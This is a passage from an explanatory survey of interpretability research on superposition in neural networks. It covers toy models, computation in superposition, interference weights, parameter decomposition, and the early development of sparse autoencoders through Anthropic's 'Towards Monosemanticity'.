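- Every feature had to be a direction, because the compression step is linear. The toy model therefore can't test the linear representation hypothesis.
- The loss rewarded the network for rebuilding all the features. A language model learns to predict the next token, and has no use for a feature that doesn't help with that.

The compressed layer also has no activation function, and therefore no neurons. To study polysemantic neurons, the researchers added a ReLU to that layer. On dense data each neuron represented one feature, on very sparse data each represented several, and at intermediate sparsity a single network had neurons of both kinds. But the extra ReLU did not help the network copy features, and where possible the network used positive biases to keep its neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.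 A further model, which had to compute absolute values, avoided this problem.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged these limits, writing that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but were much less sure of the geometry, which they thought might be "too elegant to be true".

The researchers' main evidence that the toy models resembled real networks was that the models reproduced known facts about those networks. InceptionV1, for example, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are presumably rarer than the edges that early layers detect. This is some evidence, but not strong evidence, because the researchers knew these facts when they designed the models and polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

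### An exact solution for the smallest network

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind tested the phase diagram by calculating the expected loss exactly for two features in one dimension, leaving out the biases. This gave him the loss for every possible pair of weights, whereas the theoretical diagram had compared only three candidates.

Most of the best solutions looked like one of the three, but McGrath also found one that nobody had considered, called the "confused feature" solution. When both features are important and frequently active, the best weights are about 1/√2 for each, so the two features point in the same direction and the network outputs their average for both. If both are always active, the loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for storing them in opposite directions or dropping one. This solution depends partly on the model having no biases, because a network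 that drops one feature and uses a bias to output that feature's average value of ½ also has a loss of 1/12.

McGrath's solution also showed that in some places the best weights changed smoothly with sparsity rather than switching abruptly at a boundary, which explained a blurry region in the middle of the diagram. At some settings the loss had two separate low points, and training could settle in the worse one. McGrath suggested that this might explain why features in the paper's larger toy models jumped between fractions of a dimension during training, with the loss dropping suddenly each time.

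### Capacity without the polytopes

A month later, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked which of these results would hold in a different toy model. Their network must output the sum of the features' squares, each weighted by the feature's importance, instead of copying its input. It has fewer neurons than there are features. The neurons square their inputs, which makes it possible to solve for the best weights with algebra.

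Scherlis and colleagues treat dimensions as a limited resource. The *capacity* of a feature is the same quantity as D, and they proved that the capacities of all features can't add up to more than m. The best network allocates capacity where it reduces the loss most. Dividing a dimension among several features makes sense if extra capacity for a feature brings diminishing returns, but if it brings increasing returns, it is better to give some features a full dimension and others nothing.

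The features' *kurtosis* determines which of these applies. For a feature that averages zero, kurtosis is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average square. It is high when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and in this model features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is higher than that. A feature that is active with probability p, and uniformly distributed over a range centered on zero when active, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), so sharing requires p to be below 0.6.

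Their formulas can also be used to predict which features share dimensions. Suppose a model has three dimensions for six features, five of them equally important, and each feature is active 5% of the time, which gives a kurtosis of 36. The sixth feature gets its own dimension if it is more than about 2.3 times as important as each of the others. It is not represented if it is less than about 0.09 times as important, and in between it shares dimensions with other features.

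Both toy models therefore give the same main result: the most important features get their own dimensions, the least important get none, and sparse features in between share dimensions. This makes it less likely that superposition was an accident of one setup. But the shapes differ. In the squaring model, capacity rises smoothly with importance, with no flat region at ½, and all the features that share dimensions form one large group with widely spread interference, rather than separate pairs or pentagons. Scherlis and colleagues attribute the difference to the losses, since scaling each small group separately helps the copying network but not the squaring model.

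The difference matters in practice because a layer made of small groups can be rotated so that each neuron mixes only a few features, while with one large group every rotation leaves neurons that mix many. Kshitij Sachan also reported that the phase diagram of the original model looked quite different with other activation functions. Within weeks of the paper's release, there was good reason to think that the polytopes depended on its particular network and loss.

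### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Other work questioned whether polysemantic neurons mean that a network has too few neurons for its features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) started training with negative neuron biases and got more monosemantic neurons without increasing the loss, even in some networks with fewer neurons than features. Two networks can therefore do equally well on the same data with different numbers of polysemantic neurons, and a diagram based only on sparsity and importance can't show that difference.

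In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons for every feature and found that many neurons were still polysemantic. Because the weights start out random, some neurons happen to respond slightly to two features. Training then strengthens both connections, and pressure toward sparse activations can preserve them. In a post on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, they present this as a second explanation that can hold alongside the usual one.

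Features can easily end up sharing a neuron by chance. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 26 neurons would receive two or more. Even with 10,000 neurons, there would be about a 39% chance that at least two features shared one.

In these experiments, however, two features were never active on the same input, so sharing a neuron did no harm. If features sometimes appeared together, a shared neuron would cause errors, and training might separate the features. So it is uncertain how many of a language model's polysemantic neurons arise this way.

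## The picture of a small network imitating a larger sparse one

The main toy model of 2022 stores features and reads them back, but a language model also has to calculate new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues suggested that networks can do this in superposition too, and that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the imaginary larger network, every feature has its own neuron and features don't interfere with each other. The real network does roughly the same calculations with far fewer neurons, and interference between features makes its results noisy.

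This picture appeals to interpretability researchers because the larger network would be much easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues argued that anyone who could list all of a model's features could "unfold" its activations into those of the larger network, where each neuron has one meaning.

### Fitting calculations as well as values

Suppose the larger network has a neuron for the first name Michael, another for the surname Jordan, and a third that is active only when both names are present, which helps the network predict words about basketball. If the first two neurons each output 0 or 1, the third can compute ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), which is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise.

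A smaller network can store the two names as overlapping directions. To imitate the third neuron, which combines them, it also needs an activation function. If a layer computes more such functions than it has neurons, the functions must share neurons, which is called *computation in superposition*. This is harder than storage because the network must keep one combination from triggering the results of others.

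### Absolute values with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on absolute values. Each feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The network must output |x| for every feature:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The obvious way to compute each feature's absolute value is with two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

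The researchers then trained networks with n = 100 features and m = 40 neurons. At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before. As in the copying experiments, when the data became sparser, neurons became polysemantic and the network represented more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many neurons had one large weight and a few small ones, so nearly all their strongest activations came from one feature, while their weaker activations came from a mixture of features. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

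Elhage and colleagues worked out how two features, a and b, use the same neuron in a network with only a little sharing. The neuron's input weights are 2 for a and −½ for b. Its output weights are ½ for a and 2 for b, so each feature comes out at the right strength. But the errors are very unequal. When a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron's value is 2, and the output for b receives a false signal of 4. When a = 0 and b = −1, the neuron's value is ½, and the output for a receives a false signal of only ¼.

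A second neuron deals with the large error. It responds when a is positive and pushes the output for b below zero, where the final ReLU removes it. In this example, the second neuron computes ReLU(a) and has an invented weight of −5 on the output for b:

| Input (a, b) | Shared neuron | Output for a | Output for b, shared neuron only | Output for b, both neurons | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
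| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| (0, −1) | ½ | ¼ | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2½ | 1¼ | 5 | 0 | 1, 1 |

The network loses b when both features are active, which is rare if the features are sparse. As in the storage model, the network turns positive interference into negative interference that a ReLU can remove.

These experiments show that training can produce shared calculations, though very simple ones. An absolute value depends on one feature, whereas recognizing Michael Jordan means combining two. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes the computation in this early work as largely trivial. Elhage and colleagues also couldn't use the loss to measure how much extra computation the sharing allowed, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

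### How much computation could fit

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the task of computing the AND of every pair of n on/off features, of which at most k are active at once. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron stays at zero unless at least two features in its subset are active. To check whether features 3 and 8 are both active, you average all the neurons connected to both. If both are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only feature 3 of the pair is active, a neuron outputs more than zero only when its subset contains another active feature. Few of the subsets do, so the average stays close to zero.

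For a fixed k, the number of neurons that keeps the error below ε grows like (log n)⁸/ε². This is far smaller than the roughly n²/2 neurons of the one-per-pair solution only when n is enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the eighth power of the base-2 logarithm is about 25 billion. An error limit of 0.1 multiplies this by 100. The theorem gives only the growth rate, not the constant that multiplies it. If that constant is 1, the construction uses 2.5 trillion neurons, compared with half a trillion for one neuron per pair. A smaller constant could reverse the comparison.

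If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly like √n instead. Errors can also build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with layers that correct errors in the stored features. They argue that a network m neurons wide could then imitate a sparse circuit roughly m^1.5 wide. They assume on/off features and sparse activity throughout, and acknowledge that their view of networks could turn out to be "thoroughly confused".

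They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes all the pairwise ANDs readable. If a probe can detect "Michael and Jordan" in a model's activations, that doesn't show that the model learned this combination or uses it.

Newgas trained networks on the pairwise task and got a different design. The task had 100 features, three active at a time, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Every neuron had a sizable connection to every feature, and each connection had one of two weights, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any two features, the neurons form four groups: one with the positive weight for both, one with the negative weight for both, and two mixed groups. Adding the outputs of the first two groups, subtracting those of the mixed groups and multiplying by 4 gives approximately the AND. With a bias of 0.05, both features together produce 0.25 in the first group and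 zero in the rest, so the result is 1. One feature alone produces 0.15 in the first group and 0.15 in one mixed group, which cancel.

The networks kept this design even when they had enough neurons for every pair, but they began to use cruder solutions when around ten features were active. The task was also easier than a language model's in some ways, since each input feature had its own coordinate and the network had a large trainable layer just for reading out the answers.

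Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how much any such network could compute. They consider a network that can compute any ordered list of n ANDs, given the right weights. The same n ANDs can be ordered in n! ways, so the weights must contain at least log₂(n!) bits, or roughly n log n, to specify one order. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that requires 2.3 million weights, or a single square layer of about 1,500 neurons.

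In general, the number of neurons needed to compute n features grows at least as fast as √(n log n), so m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features. The number of features they can store grows exponentially with m, so doubling a layer's width roughly squares the number it can store but only about quadruples the number it can compute. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to their limit, using about √n log n neurons when only a few inputs are active.

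If this limit applies to language models, the imagined network can't be exponentially larger than the real one. But the proof concerns networks that can learn any list in a large family, and a particular calculation may need fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that this is true of the all-pairs task, which has about n²/2 outputs. Adler and Shavit's formula would require more than n neurons for that many outputs, but Hänni and colleagues' construction uses only about √n because the list never changes.

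### The dispute over 100 functions in 50 neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. The network had 50 neurons and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. A *residual connection* carried the input around the neurons and added it to their output. This supplied the x, leaving the neurons to compute the 100 ReLUs.

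A simple solution computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly, with one neuron each, and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, and several neurons contributed to each function. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, and used the separate name "compressed computation".

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the advantage to an accident of the design in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), first published as a forum post in 2025. Each feature had a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. Such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so each feature returned through the residual connection is mixed with a little of the other 99. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting this mixture, a task unrelated to computing ReLUs. In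 effect, their target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the corrections.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. The simple solution ignores half the features. When an ignored feature is active, its average squared error is ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, because half its values are negative and need no output, and x² averages ⅓ over the positive half. Averaging over all features gives a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. A network trained with M and then retrained without it immediately returned to this loss. With random matrices in place of M, the network's advantage grew as the typical size of the entries rose to about 0.03, then shrank as they got larger.

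This is good evidence that the mixture caused the advantage, though it doesn't fully explain what the network learned. Bhagat and colleagues built another network by hand using only M, and it beat the simple solution but not the trained network.

Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote both papers, then found a way to make a similar network share its neurons among features. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and made each feature active 2% of the time. With squared error, the network still learned only 50 of the 100 features. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

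The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily than squaring does. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.7. The total squared errors are 1 and 0.98, but the totals for the fourth power are 1 and 0.48. Switching to the fourth power made the network treat its features much more evenly. The standard deviation of their errors, divided by the mean error, fell from 0.999 to about 0.03, and every other exponent above 2 that the researchers tried gave a similar result.

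In the new solution, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To test whether these sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto the neurons of another. In every case, the second feature then had the strongest output. Given the list of sets, they could describe the network with three numbers: a weight for neurons in a feature's set, a weight for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. This version's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, while the simple solution's loss was about 28 times as high. The main drawback of sharing neurons was that the network's outputs averaged 81% of their correct size.

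This is much stronger evidence of computation in superposition than the earlier network, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing term and worked out most of the mechanism. But they had to choose a loss that rewards spreading the errors, and language models train on a different one. The 2022 absolute-value network did share neurons under squared error, perhaps because it had a final ReLU, which this network lacks, to remove negative interference. The two researchers also don't know whether their solution would still arise in networks with several layers.

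### Interference weights

Even if a language model imitates a larger network, its weights don't show the larger network directly. In the informal Anthropic note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain that when two layers hold features in superposition, the connections between those features also overlap. A larger network that only copies three features would connect each feature to itself with weight 1 and to the others with weight 0. When the three features are arranged as a triangle in two dimensions, each also connects to the other two with weight −½. Olah and colleagues call these extra connections *interference weights*. These weights affect the real network's output but don't correspond to any calculation in the larger one.

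In one experiment, researchers trained two toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Comparisons between small language models in *Towards Monosemanticity* looked similar, which suggests that language models have interference weights too. The resemblance is weak evidence, however, because the researchers stopped training early to make the results look more alike.

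In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, some useful weights were no larger than the interference weights. Discarding the small weights would therefore remove part of the real calculation. A better test is to remove a connection and see whether the loss rises, but 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections to test.

Olah and colleagues write in their note that interference weights may be "the fundamental bottleneck" in understanding a model as a whole. Anthropic developed attribution graphs largely to avoid these weights. The graphs trace how a model produces its output on a single prompt. Olah and colleagues also think safety researchers could probably ignore interference weights because the model gains nothing from them, but they are not fully convinced.

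### Looking for the larger network in the weights

*Parameter decomposition* tries to split a network's weights into the parts of the imagined larger network. Braun and colleagues introduced their 50-neuron network to test one such method, which looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few used on any given input. In a storage model with five features in two dimensions, they recovered one component per feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 10% too short.

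In the 50-neuron network, the method found a component for each of the 100 functions, although some components also computed part of a second function. This now looks like a weaker test of the method, since the network's advantage came from the mixing term. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their own network as a replacement.

The method also assumes that the small network's weights are a sum of the larger network's parts, which Olah and colleagues doubt. Suppose a network stores two features in opposite directions and must double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, but adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4.

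Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a version that could handle larger networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used a successor on a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 main weight matrices into pieces that each read from one direction and write to another. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) develops the same view of what each piece does.

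About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Many of the pieces in use responded to recognizable kinds of text. When Bushnaq and colleagues weakened or removed the pieces that the method marked as unnecessary, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02, levels the original model had reached after 27% and 8% of its training, respectively. An algorithm that searched for the most damaging combination of removals could wreck the model's predictions, so some of the supposedly unnecessary pieces did matter, at least in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack.

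The result also doesn't show a network larger than the original. Ten thousand pieces in 24 matrices is an average of about 415 per matrix, and a matrix of this size can have up to 768 pieces with no overlap. Some matrices may have more pieces than the average, and the method could have missed some pieces because it penalizes using many.

Other evidence from language models is indirect. Error correction is central to Hänni and colleagues' deep networks, and they cite, as weak evidence, experiments in which small changes to the activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, barely affected its output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggesting that large language models correct errors in specific features. But small disturbances could have little effect on a model for other reasons.

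To demonstrate computation in superposition in a language model, researchers would need to identify more functions than a layer has neurons, then show that the layer computes them and that the model uses the results. None of these studies does this. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in a footnote that one would first have to accept that networks beyond toy size have "ground truth" mechanisms at all.

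## From toy model to method, September 2022 to October 2023

Unfolding a model's activations into those of an imagined larger network requires a list of the model's features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues used the term "solution to superposition" for any method that provides such a list, whether it changes the model or only analyzes it.

Because directions overlap in superposition, you can't build the list one feature at a time by finding an interpretable direction, removing it from the space and searching what remains. For example, removing one direction of the triangle from its plane leaves only a line, on which the other two features are shorter and now point in opposite directions.

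### Three routes

Elhage and colleagues described three ways to solve superposition:

- Train a model that doesn't use it.
- Train an ordinary model, then search its activations for an *overcomplete basis*, a set of feature directions that outnumber the dimensions.
- Combine the two, by training a model with less superposition so that the search is easier.

The first route was easy in the toy models, where a penalty on the activations of the compressed layer removed superposition but raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected removing superposition to hurt a language model much more, since superposition may make the model behave like a far larger one. But they also saw a possible way around this. The practical limit on a model is the amount of arithmetic, and a network can have many neurons without using them all on every input. *Mixture-of-experts* models already divide their neurons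 into blocks and run only a few at a time, so neurons specialized in German need not run on French text. If a network did arithmetic only for its active neurons, it could replace each polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones with almost no extra computation.

The second route leaves the model unchanged, so it can't harm performance, but the search may take a lot of compute. Bricken and colleagues later gave the example of a layer with 10,000 neurons and an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron. Each of the million latents has 10,000 weights for reading the layer and 10,000 for rebuilding it, so the autoencoder has 20 billion weights.

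For the combined route, Elhage and colleagues argued that slightly reducing superposition should barely increase a model's loss. Training should bring the model to the amount of superposition that minimizes its loss, and small changes near a minimum have almost no effect on the loss.

### Sparse networks with polysemantic neurons

Anthropic tried all three approaches over the following year. The first, building a model without superposition, initially seemed the cleanest. The team thought that even a model that performed badly would be useful for research, because its features would be known.

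The results were discouraging. Bricken and colleagues came to think that SoLU had made some neurons easier to interpret by making others harder. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger had found toy networks that could be monosemantic without a higher loss, but further experiments suggested that this depended on the task they had chosen.

Brian Chen, a member of Bricken's team, then produced models with activations so sparse that neurons typically fired alone. A layer with only one active neuron at a time cannot represent features as overlapping directions, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. Chen explained this with the one-neuron example of features A to D. Language models train on the same loss as that example, cross-entropy, which can favor a vague signal about several features over a precise signal about one.

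Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model. Chen's example proves only that training can favor a polysemantic neuron, so the general conclusion depends on experiments that the paper describes briefly. Still, the conclusion persuaded the team to concentrate on analyzing ordinary models. Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't favor polysemantic units in the same way, because it uses squared error. If it did, the autoencoder's latents might also be polysemantic.

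### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder reverses the order of the main toy model, expanding first and compressing afterward. It starts with an activation vector x from a trained model, expands it into a longer list f of latent values, and uses these to rebuild x. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the two steps are:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first step is the *encoder*. It subtracts a learned constant vector b_d, takes the dot product of the result with each latent's encoder weights, adds a bias for each latent and sets negative values to zero. The second step is the *decoder*. Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds them up. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce

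‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

As in Olshausen and Field's cost, the first term is the squared error and the second penalizes activity, here through the sum of the latent values. The directions must have length 1; otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

Suppose an autoencoder has three latents, its encoder and decoder both use the directions of the triangle, and all biases are zero. Like the toy model, it reconstructs a single active feature exactly. If the feature's strength is 2 and λ = 0.2, the loss is 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

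When two features are active at strength 1, this encoder outputs only 0.5 for each. A slower method that adjusted the values until the rebuilt vector matched the input would recover both in full.

Bricken and colleagues knew that sparse autoencoders were a weak form of dictionary learning, and preferred them partly for that reason. They had tried several standard methods and run into overfitting. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the model can't extract, since a model can't solve a hard search problem in the middle of a calculation. An autoencoder's encoder resembles an ordinary neuron layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the model is. They also preferred autoencoders because they can be trained on billions of vectors.

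To work out what a latent means, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages where the latent is most active. They can also multiply its decoder direction by the model's later weights to see which next tokens it makes more likely, or fix the latent at zero or at a high value and see how the model's output changes. The autoencoder never trains on the model's output, so the second and third methods can be used to check the first.

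### Why the latent values come out too small

The penalty on the latent values also distorts them. Suppose a single latent should have the value 1, and λ = 0.2. If the autoencoder uses the value f, its loss is

(1 − f)² + 0.2f

At the true value, f = 1, the loss is 0.2. The minimum is at f = 0.9, where the loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. When a latent is active alone, the autoencoder does best by underestimating its value by λ/2. This *shrinkage* affects weak features most, since 0.3 becomes 0.2 and anything below 0.1 becomes 0.

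Later designs avoid it in different ways. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes three. Gated autoencoders use one calculation to select the active latents and another to estimate their values. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent and leave values above it unchanged, so with a threshold of 0.5, the latent in the example could keep its value of 1. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest values on each input and set the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

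TopK replaces one choice with another, which is how many latents to keep. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 true features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

### Known and unknown directions

Elhage and colleagues based their hope of unfolding activations on *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering a long, sparse list of numbers from a smaller number of weighted sums. If the weights are random and k of the n values are nonzero, you can almost always recover the list from on the order of k log(n/k) sums. For 10 active features out of 100,000, k ln(n/k) is about 92. Even multiplied by a modest constant, this is fewer than the 512 neurons in the small model Bricken and colleagues studied.

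But this guarantee applies only if you already know the directions. An autoencoder must learn them from the activation vectors, and it can reconstruct those vectors well using the wrong directions.

For example, suppose "red" and "square" have directions at right angles, and both are often present with strength 1. Two latents, one for each feature, rebuild the vector exactly and have a total value of 2. A single latent for "red square", pointing halfway between the two, also rebuilds it exactly, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is lower for the single latent, so if the autoencoder has spare latents, training will favor adding one for the combination, even though the model may have no such feature.

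Sparse autoencoders do make this mistake on artificial data. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) describes autoencoders that learned combinations instead of the true features, whatever the learning rate or the size of the penalty. The problem largely remained even when 75% of the training examples contained one true feature by itself. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them.

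### The interim report of December 2022

Three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested whether a sparse autoencoder could find unknown directions. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they created artificial activation vectors with m = 256 dimensions from n = 512 features, each a random direction. On average, five features were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together.

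They scored each autoencoder by finding the latent with the highest cosine similarity to each true direction, then averaging those similarities. A score of 1 means the autoencoder has found every feature. With a suitable penalty, the simple autoencoder scored close to 1. It worked well with penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3, and with up to eight times as many latents as features.

The three researchers were slightly surprised, because they had thought an autoencoder might rebuild the vectors accurately without finding the features. Their data were easier than a language model's in at least one way, since they contained only twice as many features as dimensions.

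With a real model, nobody can calculate this score. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge therefore looked for other signs of a good autoencoder that they could check against the artificial data:

- *Dead latents*, which are never active, appeared when the autoencoder had more latents than there were features, or when the penalty was too high.
- Over the right range of penalties, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant, then rose sharply when the penalty became too high.
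- Autoencoders of different sizes agreed most on their directions when the smaller one had the right number of latents.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, and the signs looked different from before. Even with 102,400 latents, none were dead, which could have meant that the model had more than 400 features for each of the 256 dimensions in its main activation vector. But autoencoders of different sizes agreed poorly, with average similarities never above about 0.4. The researchers urged great caution about the feature count and suspected they might not have trained the autoencoders for long enough.

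They also doubted that the method would be affordable. If the count was right, analyzing a large model might cost more than training it, and they wrote that building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive". This work, the first of the three to use sparse autoencoders on a language model, thus leaned toward an approach that Anthropic later abandoned.

*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a June 2023 post, reports a successful replication of the results on artificial data and mentions others by Trenton Bricken and Adam Shai. It also mentions an update in which the method looked more promising on an extremely small language model. By the end of July, forum users had written several more posts that tested, extended or explained the method.

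In a later comment on the report, Sharkey regretted that the team had divided the penalty by the number of latents, which made good settings harder to find, and that the language-model autoencoders were probably undertrained. Sharkey also regretted giving a specific number of features, because many readers took it more seriously than the team had intended. Sharkey listed shrinkage among the method's remaining problems, and suspected that the latents were too narrow and didn't match the features that matter most to the model's calculations.

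### Autoencoders on Pythia

Sharkey supervised the next major test. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small public language models. The work was mainly on the *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, which has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. The autoencoders used the same weights for encoding and decoding. Training on 5 to 50 million activation vectors took less than an hour on one graphics card, so researchers outside large companies could use the method.

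An automatic procedure from OpenAI scored thousands of latents. GPT-4 read passages that activated a latent and wrote a description of what it responds to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other passages, and the latent's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

In early layers, the latents scored far higher on average than single coordinates, random directions and the directions found by principal component analysis or *independent component analysis*, an older method that looks for directions with unusually uneven activity. By layer 4 of the six-layer model, the latents were only about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they were hardly better than any of the alternatives. The autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or the scoring may be at fault, since latents near the output may be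 easier to describe by their effect on the next token, which GPT-4 did not see.

High averages also leave room for many unclear latents. Cunningham and colleagues published results for the first five latents in one autoencoder, in arbitrary order:

| GPT-4's description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
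| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

Another experiment tested whether the latents affect what the model does. Given the text "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" instead of "Bob", saved the latent values, and copied some of them into the run on the original text. Copying a few latents moved the model's predictions closer to those for the "Vanessa" version than copying the same number of principal components did. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over principal components. This is better evidence than readable descriptions, though it comes from one task.

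The autoencoders also lost a good deal of information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's *perplexity* from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. On layers with neurons, many latents were dead. Some autoencoders had twice as many latents as neurons, but fewer than half of those latents were active enough to score, so there were fewer usable directions than neurons.

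Autoencoders with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as high as those with more. The scores therefore show that sparse directions are easier to describe than the alternatives, but they provide little evidence about whether the model has more features than dimensions.

### *Towards Monosemanticity*

Anthropic published its own results in October 2023. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer language model because training it took little compute and they could trace almost directly how each latent affects the output. They collected 8 billion activation vectors from its 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns one with 4,096. They periodically reset dead latents to point toward activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

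One latent responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises to 98% when the latent's value is above 5 and falls to 25% for its weakest activations. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at a high value made the model produce Arabic script after a list of numbers. No single neuron was equivalent to the latent, whose direction has sizable components along 27 neurons. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of other non-English languages.

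Bricken and colleagues picked this latent because it was easy to test. To find out how interpretable latents typically were, Adam Jermyn, a team member, rated samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, which avoided the weakness of the SoLU study. The scale went up to 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't guess what the neuron represented.

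"Towards Monosemanticity" also reports a test in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a description of each latent or neuron and used the description to predict which tokens it would make more likely. Claude's accuracy averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

A control experiment exposed a problem with another automatic test, in which Claude predicted a latent's activations from its description. The team shuffled the language model's weights, destroying what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the real model's. Many of them responded to one particular token every time it appeared, which makes a latent very easy to describe. Human raters scored the real model's latents higher, and Claude's predictions about output tokens were close to chance for the shuffled model.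 Automatic scores based only on activations, including those that Cunningham and colleagues used, can therefore be high even when a model has learned nothing.

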